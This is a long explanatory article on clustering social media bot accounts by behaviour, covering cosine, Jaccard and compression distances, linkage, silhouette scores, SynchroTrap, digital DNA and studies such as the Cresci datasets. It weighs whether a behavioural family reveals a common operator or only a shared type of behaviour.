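# Bot families on social media: clustering accounts by behaviour and what the clusters show about campaigns

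## What a behavioural family is and how accounts are clustered

A behavioural family, or bot family, is a group of social media accounts that a clustering method puts together because their recorded activity is similar. Most of the accounts in such studies are bots, accounts whose posts or actions come wholly or largely from software. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a bot classifier on roughly 200 million Twitter users who had posted about seven events, and it labelled about a fifth of them as bots. That is too many accounts to read one by one, so researchers sort them by behaviour.

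Researchers disagree about what a family is evidence of. Some take it as a sign that one operator is behind many accounts. Others see it as a type of behaviour that unrelated people can adopt independently. Still others treat it as a lead that proves nothing without evidence of joint action or common control. The literature uses several key terms loosely, so the disagreement is hard to follow without fixed definitions.

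Definitions of "bot" vary. Ng and Carley collected definitions from academic papers and from industry, and found that many require bots to be malicious. They object that the same software can spread disinformation or post public health notices, and they define a bot only by what it does, as an automated account that handles content or makes and breaks relationships. By that definition, a set of weather bots can be a family just as a set of spam bots can. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) distinguishes fully automated accounts, partly automated ones ("cyborgs") and accounts that people, sometimes hired freelancers, run by hand. A freelancer who pastes the same text all day may leave much the same record as a script, so a family can include accounts that are not bots.

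The accounts in a family may share a template, an operator or a campaign. A template is a script, text pattern or set of parameters that generates the behaviour of several accounts. An operator is the person or organisation that controls a set of accounts, and a botnet (or bot farm) is a set of bots under one operator. A campaign is a set of actions by several accounts towards one goal over a limited time.

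Security analysts already distinguish a campaign from the people responsible for it. The STIX Project's *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors*, guidance for a shared format in which organisations exchange threat reports, treats a campaign as activity within a span of time and a threat actor as the entity that carries it out. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, allows for activity that nobody has attributed and for operations involving several unaffiliated groups. Writers about social media are less careful. For example, *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (2020) applies "botnet" to dense clusters in a graph of accounts that copy one another, so a reader cannot tell whether the accounts share an owner or merely copy each other.

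### An invented case

Suppose a programmer sells a script that posts a line of advertising and a link every three hours. A shoe shop buys it to run 30 accounts, and an unrelated betting site buys it to run 20. A regional newspaper has written its own program, which posts a headline and a link every three hours from 5 accounts. The shop also runs 10 accounts on a different script, which replies to people who mention shoes. In the last week of November, the shop uses all its accounts to promote one sale, and a manufacturer that wants the same stock sold promotes the sale too, with 12 accounts that post videos.

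A researcher who clusters all these accounts by the form and rhythm of their posts will probably find a family of 55, made up of 30 accounts from the shop, 20 from the betting site and 5 from the newspaper. Of these, 50 use the purchased template. The shop operates 40 accounts, which fall into two families. The campaign involves 52 accounts, two operators and three kinds of behaviour. It is over by December, but the accounts remain active.

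The 55 accounts do behave alike, so the clustering is correct. But if the researcher now announces a botnet of 55 accounts promoting shoes, the announcement will be wrong in several ways. The newspaper does not use the script, and the betting site does not belong to the shop. Of the 55 accounts, 25 never promoted the sale, and 22 accounts that did promote it are missing.

### Families in malware research

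The word "family" has an older and firmer meaning in the study of malicious software. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, define a malware family as a collection of malicious files that originate from the same source code. An analyst who has the file can check this shared origin, though examining one specimen thoroughly may take hours or days. Their labelling tool, ClarAVy, also separates family names from the names of hacking groups, campaigns and operations. Antivirus products tend to print both kinds of name in the same place, so Joyce and colleagues had to compile a list of more than 250 group, campaign and operation names by hand.

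Malware researchers can test how well behaviour matches descent because the code supplies an independent label, and the match is imperfect. *Virtual Machine Introspection Based Malware Behavior Profiling and Family Grouping* (2017) compares variants by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets of behaviours and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Variants of the Korgo family are the closest in the comparison, at an average distance of 0.147, but even they split into two main behaviour groups. *Learning Malware Representation based on Execution Sequences* (2019) reports that three differently named families share one pattern of behaviour and that a single family can show several.

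Researchers can usually study a social media bot only through its behaviour, because its script runs on the operator's own machine. They see a list of posts, reposts and replies with their times.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked under nearly the same handicap in a malware study, *Mining Function Homology of Bot Loaders from Honeypot Logs*. They studied loaders, the server programs that break into routers and cameras and install malware on them. (In that field, a "bot" is the infected device.) A loader stays on the attacker's server, so a trap can't capture its code. The researchers instead left real devices open to attack, recorded the commands that arrived, and clustered the logs. They then defined eight families from the 19 resulting clusters, partly by rules of thumb. They also ran two known programs, so they knew where the commands came from for part of the data. Such knowledge,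 obtained independently of the clustering, is called ground truth. For social media accounts, it would be knowledge of what an account is or who runs it.

Even a bot's code would not establish who operates it. Mirai's author, for example, released the well-known botnet malware's source code in 2016, and other people have been building botnets from it ever since.

### From posts to numbers

The first decision in clustering accounts is which features to record. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) began with 3,389 bots and 33 features of their timing, communities, language and subject matter, such as the mean gap between posts, the number of Reddit communities a bot posts in, and how closely its replies resemble the posts they answer. They put large counts on a logarithmic scale and rescaled them to keep a very active bot's totals from outweighing everything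 else. They then dropped features that added little to the main directions of variation in the data, which left 23.

Sun and colleagues distinguish this kind of taxonomy, whose categories emerge from measurements, from a typology, whose categories the researcher sets in advance. The distinction holds, but the researchers' choices still shape their taxonomy. Of their 23 features, 13 are shares of broad topics such as gaming or politics, which the team created by manually grouping finer ones. Subject matter therefore strongly affects which Reddit bots are grouped together. Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Characterising Behavioural Families and Dynamics of Promotional Twitter Bots via Sequence-Based Modelling*, describe each post by seven properties of form and tone, and topic is not among them. Their method would probably group the shoe shop with the betting site, while Sun and colleagues'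 features would probably separate them.

Once the features are fixed, each account becomes a vector, which is just a list of numbers in a set order. Take five accounts and count their original posts, reposts and replies:

| Account | Original posts | Reposts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The next step is to say how similar two vectors are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

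cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For A and E the top line is 8×5 + 2×0 + 0×5 = 40, the lengths are √68 and √50, and the similarity is 0.686. Subtracting from 1 turns it into a distance, 0.314. The full set of distances is:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.973 | 0.880 | 0.314 |
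| B | | 0.973 | 0.880 | 0.314 |
| C | | | 0.014 | 0.297 |
| D | | | | 0.211 |

Cosine distance compares the proportions of a vector and ignores its size, so A and B are at distance 0 although A posts twice as much. This suits a researcher who wants to know an account's mix of activities, but it is a poor choice for one who thinks volume is the main clue. Euclidean (straight-line) distance does reflect volume, and it puts A and B 4.1 apart, further than C and D at 1.7. Zhu and colleagues preferred Euclidean distance for their loader logs because it had worked better when different logs shared components.

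Jaccard similarity works on sets instead of counts:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

Jaccard similarity divides the number of items the two sets share by the number that appear in either. It gives odd results when applied to the kinds of post each account uses. D and E both write only original posts and replies, so their similarity is 1, even though D mostly replies and E divides its posts evenly. C and D are nearly identical by cosine similarity but score 0.33, because they share one kind of post out of three. Three broad categories are too few for a measure based only on whether each item is present. Jaccard works better with long lists of particular items, such as the links an account has posted or the users it has followed.

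### Merging accounts and cutting the tree

Hierarchical clustering builds groups from the bottom up, as Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023) describe in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*. Each item starts in its own cluster, and the two closest clusters merge at each step until, after n − 1 merges, one cluster holds all n items. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the order of the merges, and the height of each fork is the distance at which the two branches joined.

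The distance between two accounts is already in the table. The distance between two groups needs a further rule, called the linkage. Single linkage takes the closest pair:

d(U, V) = the smallest d(u, v), with u in U and v in V

Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs:

d(U, V) = (sum of d(u, v) over all pairs) / (|U| × |V|)

With the five accounts, both rules first merge A and B at 0, then C and D at 0.014. Under average linkage, E then joins C and D because its average distance to them is 0.254 (the mean of 0.297 and 0.211), compared with 0.314 to A and B. The only remaining merge is between {A, B} and {C, D, E}, and the six distances between accounts in the two groups average 0.722.

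Under single linkage, E also joins C and D, but at 0.211, because only its distance to D counts. The last merge comes at 0.314, the distance from E to A, even though A and C are 0.973 apart, close to the maximum of 1. E does half of what each side does, and one such account is enough to join the two sides. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) notes that single linkage can string clusters into long chains.

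*Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) points out that merging algorithms of this sort produce no partition until some outside criterion cuts the tree, so the tree alone does not define a set of families. In the example, the same five accounts can form one, two or three families, depending on the cut height and the linkage rule. A cut at a height of 0.4 gives two families under average linkage but one under single linkage. At 0.3, both rules give {A, B} and {C, D, E}. At 0.2, both give the same three families, with E by itself.

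To choose among possible cuts, researchers often use the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. Sträng and Dinh (2025), in *An upper bound on the silhouette evaluation metric for clustering*, give the definition. For an account i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then:

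s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

The result runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the account sits well inside its cluster, a value near 0 means it lies on a border between clusters, and a negative value means it is on average closer to another cluster than to its own. An account alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention.

In the two-family cut, A and B score 1 because they are at distance 0 from each other. E has a = 0.254 and b = 0.314, which gives a borderline score of 0.19. The average over all five accounts is 0.781, compared with 0.778 if E forms a third family. That difference of 0.003 is hardly a reason to choose either cut over the other. The score does fairly clearly rule out grouping E with A and B, since that lowers E's own score to −0.19 and the average to 0.686.

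Real data are seldom this tidy. Sun and colleagues settled on 18 types of Reddit bot, with an average silhouette of 0.245, partly because that solution was the easiest to interpret. Sträng and Dinh explain why a silhouette score alone doesn't show whether a clustering is good. When groups overlap or have irregular shapes, even the best possible division may score low. If no division of a dataset can exceed 0.30, a score of 0.29 is close to the best available. Sträng and Dinh propose a way to compute an upper limit for each dataset from the distances between its points, though this limit is not always close to the best achievable score.

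The silhouette score is also calculated from the distances without testing whether they are meaningful. It measures how neatly accounts fall into groups on the chosen features, so a score close to 1 could come from 50 accounts with one owner or from 50 accounts run by strangers who bought the same script.

### Similar habits and shared actions

The comparisons so far use accounts' overall habits. Accounts can also be alike in a more specific way, by doing the same thing to the same target at the same time.

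*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, describes an action by its type, target, content and timestamp. The vectors for A to E record only the type. A and B would still be at distance 0 if A had advertised shoes in 2012 and B a bank in 2019, even if they had never linked to the same page or interacted with the same post or person.

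Accounts with very different habits can also share most of their links. Suppose A's eight original posts carry eight different links, and within a minute of each post, C puts the same link in a reply to somebody. C's ninth reply carries a link that A never posted, and the reposts carry none. The distance between A's and C's habits is 0.973, close to the maximum, but the Jaccard similarity of their links is 8/9, or 0.89.

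Mannocci and colleagues call such a match a co-action, meaning that two accounts perform the same action on the same target or content. Researchers use co-actions to build a co-action network, in which a line joins two accounts that share items or act on the same targets, weighted by how often they do so. Accounts can be joined even if they don't follow or mention each other. Researchers usually discard the weak lines, then look for densely connected groups. SynchroTrap, a detection system that ran at Facebook, relies on repeated co-actions.

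A co-action is stronger evidence of coordination when it is less likely to arise by chance. Thousands of fans may repost a singer's announcement on the same day without coordinating. Many studies therefore give less weight to popular items, such as widely shared links, than to obscure ones. Others require a compound match, such as the same hashtags in the same order. Studies also filter by time, using windows that range from one second to a week in the work Mannocci and colleagues reviewed, though some ignore timing altogether. With the longest windows, or none, a co-action shows little more than a shared interest.

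Even a tight co-action network does not show whether one operator controls the accounts. Mannocci and colleagues describe botnets in which one botmaster commands large groups of automated accounts to act almost simultaneously. They also describe the small investors who organised on Reddit in January 2021 to buy GameStop shares and caused heavy losses for hedge funds, with no central authority giving orders.

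## The case that similar behaviour reveals a common operator

One explanation of a behavioural family is that the same person or organisation runs all its accounts. Unconnected people post at different hours, on different subjects and in different proportions. Someone who runs a thousand accounts can't give each one separate habits. That operator has a limited number of machines, a customer's deadline to meet and one program that automates most of the work, so the accounts' records will show similar behaviour. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* that a single bot may pass for a person, but a large group of bots still leaves traces of automation because its members serve a common goal.

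The argument is strongest when accounts behave alike repeatedly. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of liking the same page within the same hour on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance that they do so five days in a row is one in ten billion.

How far likeness should move an analyst towards a common operator depends on two rates:

odds of one operator, given likeness = [P(alike | one operator) / P(alike | separate operators)] × odds before looking

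Suppose 1 pair of accounts in 10,000 shares an operator, and half of those pairs behave alike. If separately run accounts behave alike once in a million pairs, similar behaviour makes the odds about 50 to 1 in favour of a common operator. If they behave alike once in a thousand pairs, perhaps because many operators buy the same script, the odds are about 20 to 1 against.

Similar behaviour reveals a common operator only if separately run accounts very rarely behave alike. Most of the experiments that support this case compared bots with human users. They show how rarely humans behave like bots, but not how often one operator's bots behave like another's.

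### One program, many accounts

The simplest reason to expect one operator's bots to behave alike is that they reuse code, and a contest in early 2015 put this idea to use. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked six research teams to find bots that were trying to influence a debate about vaccination on Twitter. According to *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016), the data came from a separate competition in autumn 2014, in which teams ran bots to counter anti-vaccine activists. A company called Pacific Social had logged that competition and knew which team operated each account. Such ground truth about operators is rare in this field.

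The researchers had four weeks to find 39 pro-vaccination bots in a dataset of 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets. They were not told how many bots there were.

Two of the teams, the company Sentimetrix and the University of Southern California, assumed that a developer would write one program and vary its parameters to produce many accounts, because building each bot by hand would be inefficient. Whatever the developer left unchanged would make those accounts similar, so a cluster that contained one known bot was a good place to look for more.

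Sentimetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts. It then used clustering and network analysis to find 25 more, and trained a classifier on the bots found so far to find the last ten. The team finished on day 16 with one wrong guess, and the University of Southern California finished six days later with none. Both teams relied on human judgement throughout and used much more than clustering, so their success only partly supports the assumption that similar behaviour reveals a common operator.

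The Indiana University team produced more direct evidence about operators. It computed cosine distances between the feature vectors of accounts and found that bots were much closer to other bots than to humans. The distances between bots had two peaks, which Subrahmanian and colleagues attribute to the two teams that had designed the bots. This is the pattern one would expect if bots from the same team lay close together and bots from different teams lay further apart. The difference between the teams was visible even though all the bots supported the same cause on the same platform.

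This is about the best early evidence for the common-operator view because it compares operators with each other, but it covers only two, and each had designed its own type of bot. If both had bought the same program, the second peak might well have disappeared. The contest scored teams only on identifying bots, so they had no reason to measure how many bots the distances would match to the right maker.

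### Machines and deadlines

Operators' costs could also make accounts act together, even if the accounts ran different programs. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) made this economic argument and based Facebook's SynchroTrap system on it.

Cao and colleagues speculate that two kinds of constraint make accounts under one operator behave alike. Resource constraints arise because renting machines costs money and hijacked ones may go offline at any time, so an operator tends to control many accounts from a few machines within a limited period. Mission constraints come from the customer. A typical job on the underground market asks for a certain number of likes or followers within a certain number of days, which pushes many accounts towards the same target before the same deadline. The data they show fit this explanation.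 In one week, 450 accounts promoting diet pills uploaded their photos from a handful of IP addresses and switched among them together, while uploads by 450 ordinary accounts were scattered over time and came from many more addresses.

SynchroTrap treats each type of activity, such as liking pages or uploading photos, separately. It records every action as a triple:

⟨U, T, C⟩

U is the user, T is the time and C is the constraint object, which is whatever the operator is short of or aiming at. For page likes, C is the page. For photo uploads, it is the IP address. Two actions by different users match if they have the same constraint object and fall close enough together in time:

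Cᵢ = Cⱼ and |Tᵢ − Tⱼ| ≤ T_sim

T_sim is the length of the matching window, for example one hour. The system then computes a Jaccard similarity in which matched actions count as shared items:

Sim(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = matched actions / (actions of Uᵢ + actions of Uⱼ − matched actions)

Suppose one account likes page X at 10:00, Y at 10:20 and Z at 15:00. Another likes X at 10:40, Y at 11:05 and Z at 20:00. With a one-hour window, the accounts match on X and Y but not on Z, so their similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Ordinary Jaccard similarity, which doesn't use the times, would be 1.

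An account can like a page only once, so one shared page is weak evidence. SynchroTrap therefore compares two accounts' likes across all pages, and it does the same for app installs and Instagram follows. An account can log in or upload photos repeatedly from the same IP address, so for those actions SynchroTrap can also compare two accounts on one address at a time.

The last step is single-linkage clustering. Building the whole merging tree was impractical on a network with more than 600 million daily users, so Cao and colleagues set a minimum similarity in advance and discarded every pair of accounts below it. They then linked each remaining pair and collected the connected components, which are sets of accounts linked directly or through other accounts. These are the same clusters that single linkage would produce at that threshold, and computers can find them in parallel.

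Like single linkage, the shortcut can group dissimilar accounts that are connected only through a chain of similar ones. Facebook took two precautions. It discarded components with fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all accounts in the larger ones were malicious. It also cancelled an account's action only if that action matched at least one action by every other account in the cluster.

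The size threshold also helps rule out coincidence. Six hundred million users form about 180 quadrillion pairs, so even if the chance of two accounts matching by coincidence were one in ten billion, some 18 million pairs would match. A coincidence that links 200 accounts is far less likely.

An operator who knows about the system can spread the accounts' actions over time so that no two accounts match often. Cao and colleagues try to prove that this has limits. They calculate that if the detection period contains w matching windows, the number of accounts that can act on one constraint object without being caught is smaller than the number of ways to choose half of the windows. But a week has 168 one-hour windows, which puts the limit at roughly 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far more than any campaign would use. In practice, operators have to be limited by the deadlines that slower campaigns miss and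 the money that extra addresses cost.

### Counting clusters in August 2013

Cao and colleagues examined one month of SynchroTrap's output in detail. The results are now more than a decade old and describe Facebook and Instagram as they were in August 2013:

| Activity | Constraint object | Clusters | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
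| Instagram follows | User followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Facebook app installs | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Facebook photo uploads | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Facebook logins | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

In total, there were 1,156 clusters, which Cao and colleagues call campaigns, and more than two million accounts. Facebook's existing defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts in every activity where a comparison was available. Synchrony worked very well as a way of finding malicious accounts.

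The precision figures give the share of randomly sampled detected accounts that Facebook's security team confirmed as malicious. A cluster of fake accounts from three unrelated sellers would therefore have had a precision of 100%. Nobody reported checking whether the accounts in a cluster had the same operator.

The number of clusters doesn't equal the number of operators either. SynchroTrap clusters each activity separately, so an operator who uses one set of accounts to like pages and follow Instagram users appears at least twice. The five rows' total of 2.17 million accounts may also include duplicates, since an account caught both logging in and liking pages would be counted twice.

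The economic argument itself raises a further difficulty. Operators have to work with a limited number of machines, so accounts that share addresses may well share an operator. But deadlines are set by customers, and a customer who wants 50,000 likes by Friday can buy them from several sellers, whose accounts will then like the same page in the same few days. The constraint object was a target in 806 of the 1,156 clusters, so the accounts in those clusters may be linked by a shared job rather than a shared operator.

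Addresses aren't conclusive either. Cao and colleagues traced a sample of the detected addresses and found that some belonged to shared internet access points or commercial hosting services, which unrelated customers can use. On Facebook, a few addresses each served more than 100,000 users a day. Still, two accounts that log in from the same address within the same hour, week after week, are much better evidence of common control than two accounts with the same proportion of replies. Outside researchers can rarely use such evidence because only the platform sees the addresses.

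### Activity as a string of letters

Researchers outside the platforms needed a method that worked on public posts. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) proposed one in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*. They write each account's history as a string of letters, its digital DNA, and look for long stretches that many accounts share. They developed this into a full detection method in *Social Fingerprinting* (2017).

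The first choice is the alphabet. The simplest one for Twitter has three letters. In the 2017 version, A stands for an original tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet; the 2016 version swaps C and T. An account that tweets three times, replies, tweets and then retweets becomes AAACAT. Twitter let researchers collect up to 3,200 tweets per account, so these strings could have at most 3,200 letters. A second alphabet describes content, with letters for plain text, links, hashtags, mentions, media and mixtures of these. The promotional-bot study by Alzahrani and colleagues uses seven letters for each post.

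Similarity is the length of the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of letters that several strings contain. Take four short histories:

| Account | String |
|---|---|
| P | TTTATTTC |
| Q | CTTTATTA |
| R | ATTTATTT |
| S | ACACATAC |

The longest common substring for any two accounts is TTTATTT, which P and R share and which has seven letters. For three accounts it is TTTATT, with six letters, which P, Q and R share. All four accounts share at most two letters in a row, such as AT. The length cannot rise as the group size k grows, because any string that four accounts share is also shared by any three of them.

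Social Fingerprinting uses the shape of this curve. For a group of human users, the curve falls almost at once. For a large group of similar bots, it stays high and drops only once humans have to be included. The method finds the steepest drop and labels the accounts before it as bots (P, Q and R in the example). It needs no labelled accounts, though a supervised version uses them to choose the cutting point.

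Unlike SynchroTrap, the method ignores when an account acts and what it acts on. This makes it a purer and harder test of whether similar habits alone reveal a common operator.

### The known spambot groups

To test the method, the researchers needed accounts that they already knew to be bots. They assembled and published a collection that later studies have reused many times, usually as the Cresci or MIB datasets, after the first author and the project My Information Bubble. Cresci and colleagues describe the groups in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*:

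| Group | What the accounts did | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | Answered a question from the researchers | 3,474 |
| Social spambots 1 | Retweeted an Italian politician | 991 |
| Social spambots 2 | Promoted a mobile app called Talnts | 3,457 |
| Social spambots 3 | Advertised products on Amazon | 464 |
| Traditional spambots 1 | Sent spam collected for an earlier study | 1,000 |
| Traditional spambots 2 | Posted links to scams | 100 |
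| Traditional spambots 3 | Posted job offers | 433 |
| Traditional spambots 4 | Posted job offers | 1,128 |
| Fake followers | Inflated other accounts' follower counts | 3,351 |

The first group of social spambots came from the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. One of the runners-up had hired a marketing firm, which used almost 1,000 automated accounts. The accounts used stolen photographs and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations on most days. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted the post within minutes.

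People who looked at social spambots one at a time usually failed to recognise them. In a test with paid volunteers, the majority verdict was right for 91% of the traditional spambots but only 24% of the social ones. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each social group. These failures are a good reason to compare accounts with one another, whether or not similar accounts share an operator.

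Each detection test mixed one group of social spambots with an equal number of humans. On the Rome retweeters, Cresci and colleagues report that the unsupervised version of Social Fingerprinting found 97.2% of the bots, and 98.2% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On the Amazon advertisers, it flagged no humans but missed 66 of the 464 bots. An earlier classifier that judged accounts individually found only 17% of the Rome bots and 41% of the Amazon ones. A rival clustering method came close to Social Fingerprinting on both groups, so the advantage seems to come more from comparing accounts than from the DNA strings in particular. The high share of bots also made the tests easier, and performance fell when the researchers cut that share to between 1% and 10%.

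The annotators labelled bots by comparing every account with all the others and looking for common behaviour. Cresci and colleagues recommend this procedure because judging accounts one by one had failed, and they are probably right about that. But similarity therefore helped define the ground truth on which they tested a measure of similarity. A bot that behaved differently from the rest of its group was less likely to be labelled, so the method's true miss rate may be higher than reported. For the Amazon group, the two annotators agreed only moderately better than chance, and a third person settled their disagreements.

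The labels also identify bots, but only sometimes their operators. The researchers name a marketing firm as the source of the Rome group but name nobody behind the Amazon group. They bought the fake followers from three online shops and merged them into a single dataset, so that group has at least three sellers.

In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci and colleagues define a family as bots "belonging to the same bot-master and perpetrating the same illicit activity", and reason that such bots must behave alike. To infer the reverse, that bots which behave alike share an operator, one also needs to know that different operators' bots behave differently. The main detection tests don't show this, because they never put two bot groups in the same pool.

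Some of their own results suggest that the strings would do poorly on such a test. The researchers shuffled each bot's string 1,000 times to see whether bots could escape detection by changing the order of their actions. The common substrings became shorter, but the bots still stood out clearly from humans, because each bot's string consists mostly of one letter while humans use the letters fairly evenly. Much of the similarity between bots therefore comes from each bot repeating one type of action most of the time.

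By a rough calculation, the longest unbroken run of Ts in a random string of 3,200 letters, 95% of them T, is usually about 100 letters long. Two accounts that mostly retweet will therefore share a string of roughly that length even if their operators are unconnected, so a match of that length may not indicate a common operator. With three equally common letters, the longest run of Ts would be about seven. Chance, even at a 95% retweet rate, doesn't explain the strongest matches, such as the 774 letters that Cresci and colleagues found in common among 400 of the Rome bots.

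How similar accounts look also depends on the alphabet used to encode their behaviour. In the 2016 study, the Amazon bots were the most uniform group when letters stood for the type of tweet, but looked no more alike than humans when letters stood for content. Both analyses covered the same accounts, so a change of operator can't explain the difference.

### Adding pauses, targets and text

Later researchers also wrote behaviour as strings. *Social Media Bot Detection Research (2025)*, a review, describes studies that measure the strings' entropy, or unpredictability, and others that turn the strings into images for a neural network to classify. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation (2026)* uses BLOC, a language that adds symbols for pauses and content. In BLOC, p.T.r stands for a reply, a long pause, a post, another long pause and a repost. The pause symbols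 help distinguish accounts that do the same things at very different speeds.

Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, replace the longest common substring with file compression. A program such as gzip makes a file smaller by storing repeated material only once. If two accounts' histories repeat each other, the two compress together into little more space than one of them needs alone. The measure is the normalised compression distance:

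NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed length of string x, and xy is the two strings joined end to end. If each string compresses to 1,000 bytes, the distance is 0.1 when the pair compresses to 1,100 bytes and 0.9 when it compresses to 1,900. An extra post in the middle of a shared sequence would split a common substring in two, but it barely affects the compressed length. The researchers connect accounts in a network, with stronger links for smaller distances, and look for groups.

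The strings can hold almost anything, such as the posts an account retweeted, the full text of what it wrote, or the gaps between its actions, grouped by length. A string of retweeted posts records the targets of an account's actions, which digital DNA leaves out, so the method can detect shared actions as well as shared habits. Researchers don't have to design a new similarity measure for each kind of record.

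Loru and colleagues tested the method on three labelled datasets. The simplest version flags an account if its distance to at least one other account is below a threshold. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged accounts that are correct with the share of targets found, and 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | What the strings record | Best threshold | F1 | F1 of the dataset's own method |
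|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed operation in Honduras | Posts retweeted | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Italian retweeters, 2018 | Posts and users retweeted | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Purchased fake followers | Text of tweets | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The method is more flexible than purpose-built ones but slightly less accurate. When Loru and colleagues trained a classifier on positions in the network, the score rose to 0.97 for Honduras and 0.98 for the fake followers.

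No particular distance can serve as a general sign of common control. The researchers used the labels to find the best distance threshold for each dataset, and these thresholds range from 0.3 to 0.95, partly because the strings record different things. A distance of 0.8 would flag an account among the fake followers but not in the Honduras data.

The Honduras data are the most relevant to the common-operator view because Twitter had linked the accounts to a state-backed operation. Their retweeting patterns were much more similar than those of genuine users who discussed the same topics, and the accounts formed their own clusters. But the genuine users also formed clusters, so a cluster alone wasn't evidence of a common operator.

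Timing alone was even weaker evidence. In tweets about COP26, the 2021 climate summit, the method found 371 accounts that mostly acted again within about 90 seconds, many of which repeatedly promoted particular accounts or hashtags. Loru and colleagues warn that accounts matched this way have similar gaps between posts but do not necessarily coordinate or share the same content.

### One operator, several families

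If families reveal operators, the accounts of one known operator should fall into one family. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, could test this with 99 Reddit accounts that Reddit's 2017 transparency report linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert political accounts. People probably ran many of these accounts, at least in part, so this tests for a common operator more than for common code.

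The researchers modelled each account's behaviour as a policy, a set of probabilities for what it does next given how others have recently responded to it. Actions included starting a thread, commenting on one and waiting for a reply. Classifiers trained on these policies could tell the agency's 99 accounts from about 12,000 other Reddit users by their behaviour, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.949, averaged over the two classes. A comparable classifier that used the text of the posts reached 0.912. The agency's accounts were also about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute.

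But when Schneider and colleagues clustered the 99 accounts by their policies, they found three groups rather than one. In the largest, with 50 accounts, the typical member devoted about 85% of its actions to starting threads. In the second, with 31 accounts, about 73% of the typical member's actions were comments made directly on a thread. The remaining 18 accounts behaved much more like ordinary users, although they too started far more threads than ordinary users do and seldom replied to anyone.

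An analyst who assumed that each family had a different operator would have reported three operators here instead of one. The agency may have given its staff different roles, or the staff may have had different habits. Accounts in all three families were reluctant to reply, which might be a broader signature of the operator. Testing this would require comparing the agency's accounts with those of another influence operation, but the comparison group in this study was ordinary Reddit users.

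## The case that families are types of behaviour

The Internet Research Agency's accounts formed three families although one organisation ran them all. Accounts whose owners have never heard of each other can also form a single family because they do the same job. On this view, clustering produces a taxonomy in which each family is a type of bot, and similar behaviour is not evidence that accounts share an owner.

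Bots with different owners can easily end up behaving alike. Every account on a platform has the same short list of available actions. An advertiser nearly always needs a link, and repeating a text is easier than writing a new one, so two advertisers who automate their accounts independently will probably both post repeated text with links. They may also buy the same software, but the similarity doesn't depend on it. The more often unrelated bots behave alike, the weaker similar behaviour is as evidence of common ownership.

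Types can be useful even if they reveal nothing about owners. Platforms suspend bots and owners delete them, so researchers can rarely follow individual accounts for long. The master's thesis *Types of Bots* (Davis, 2019) proposes following types instead. Researchers could then ask whether link spammers are becoming rarer, or which detection methods work on them, even though the accounts keep changing.

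### Early clusterings of Twitter accounts

Researchers were sorting Twitter bots into types well before the recent studies. According to Davis, Lee and colleagues used clustering in 2011 to find duplicate spammers, duplicate @ spammers, malicious promoters and friend infiltrators.

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, clustered humans and bots together. Their bot classifier used 1,150 features of accounts' profiles, contacts, timing and language. They took the 100 most important features and grouped accounts with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters. Three of the ten clusters had high average bot scores. One contained accounts that promoted themselves, such as recruiters, and another contained very active spammers with few followers. Accounts in the third often used connected apps to share posts from services such as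 YouTube and Instagram, or posted links to news articles.

Six of the other clusters consisted mainly of people. People in one mostly retweeted, while those in another engaged more with their friends. The people who mostly retweet are clearly not all run by a single operator. The same procedure produced the bot clusters, so belonging to one is no better evidence of a common operator.

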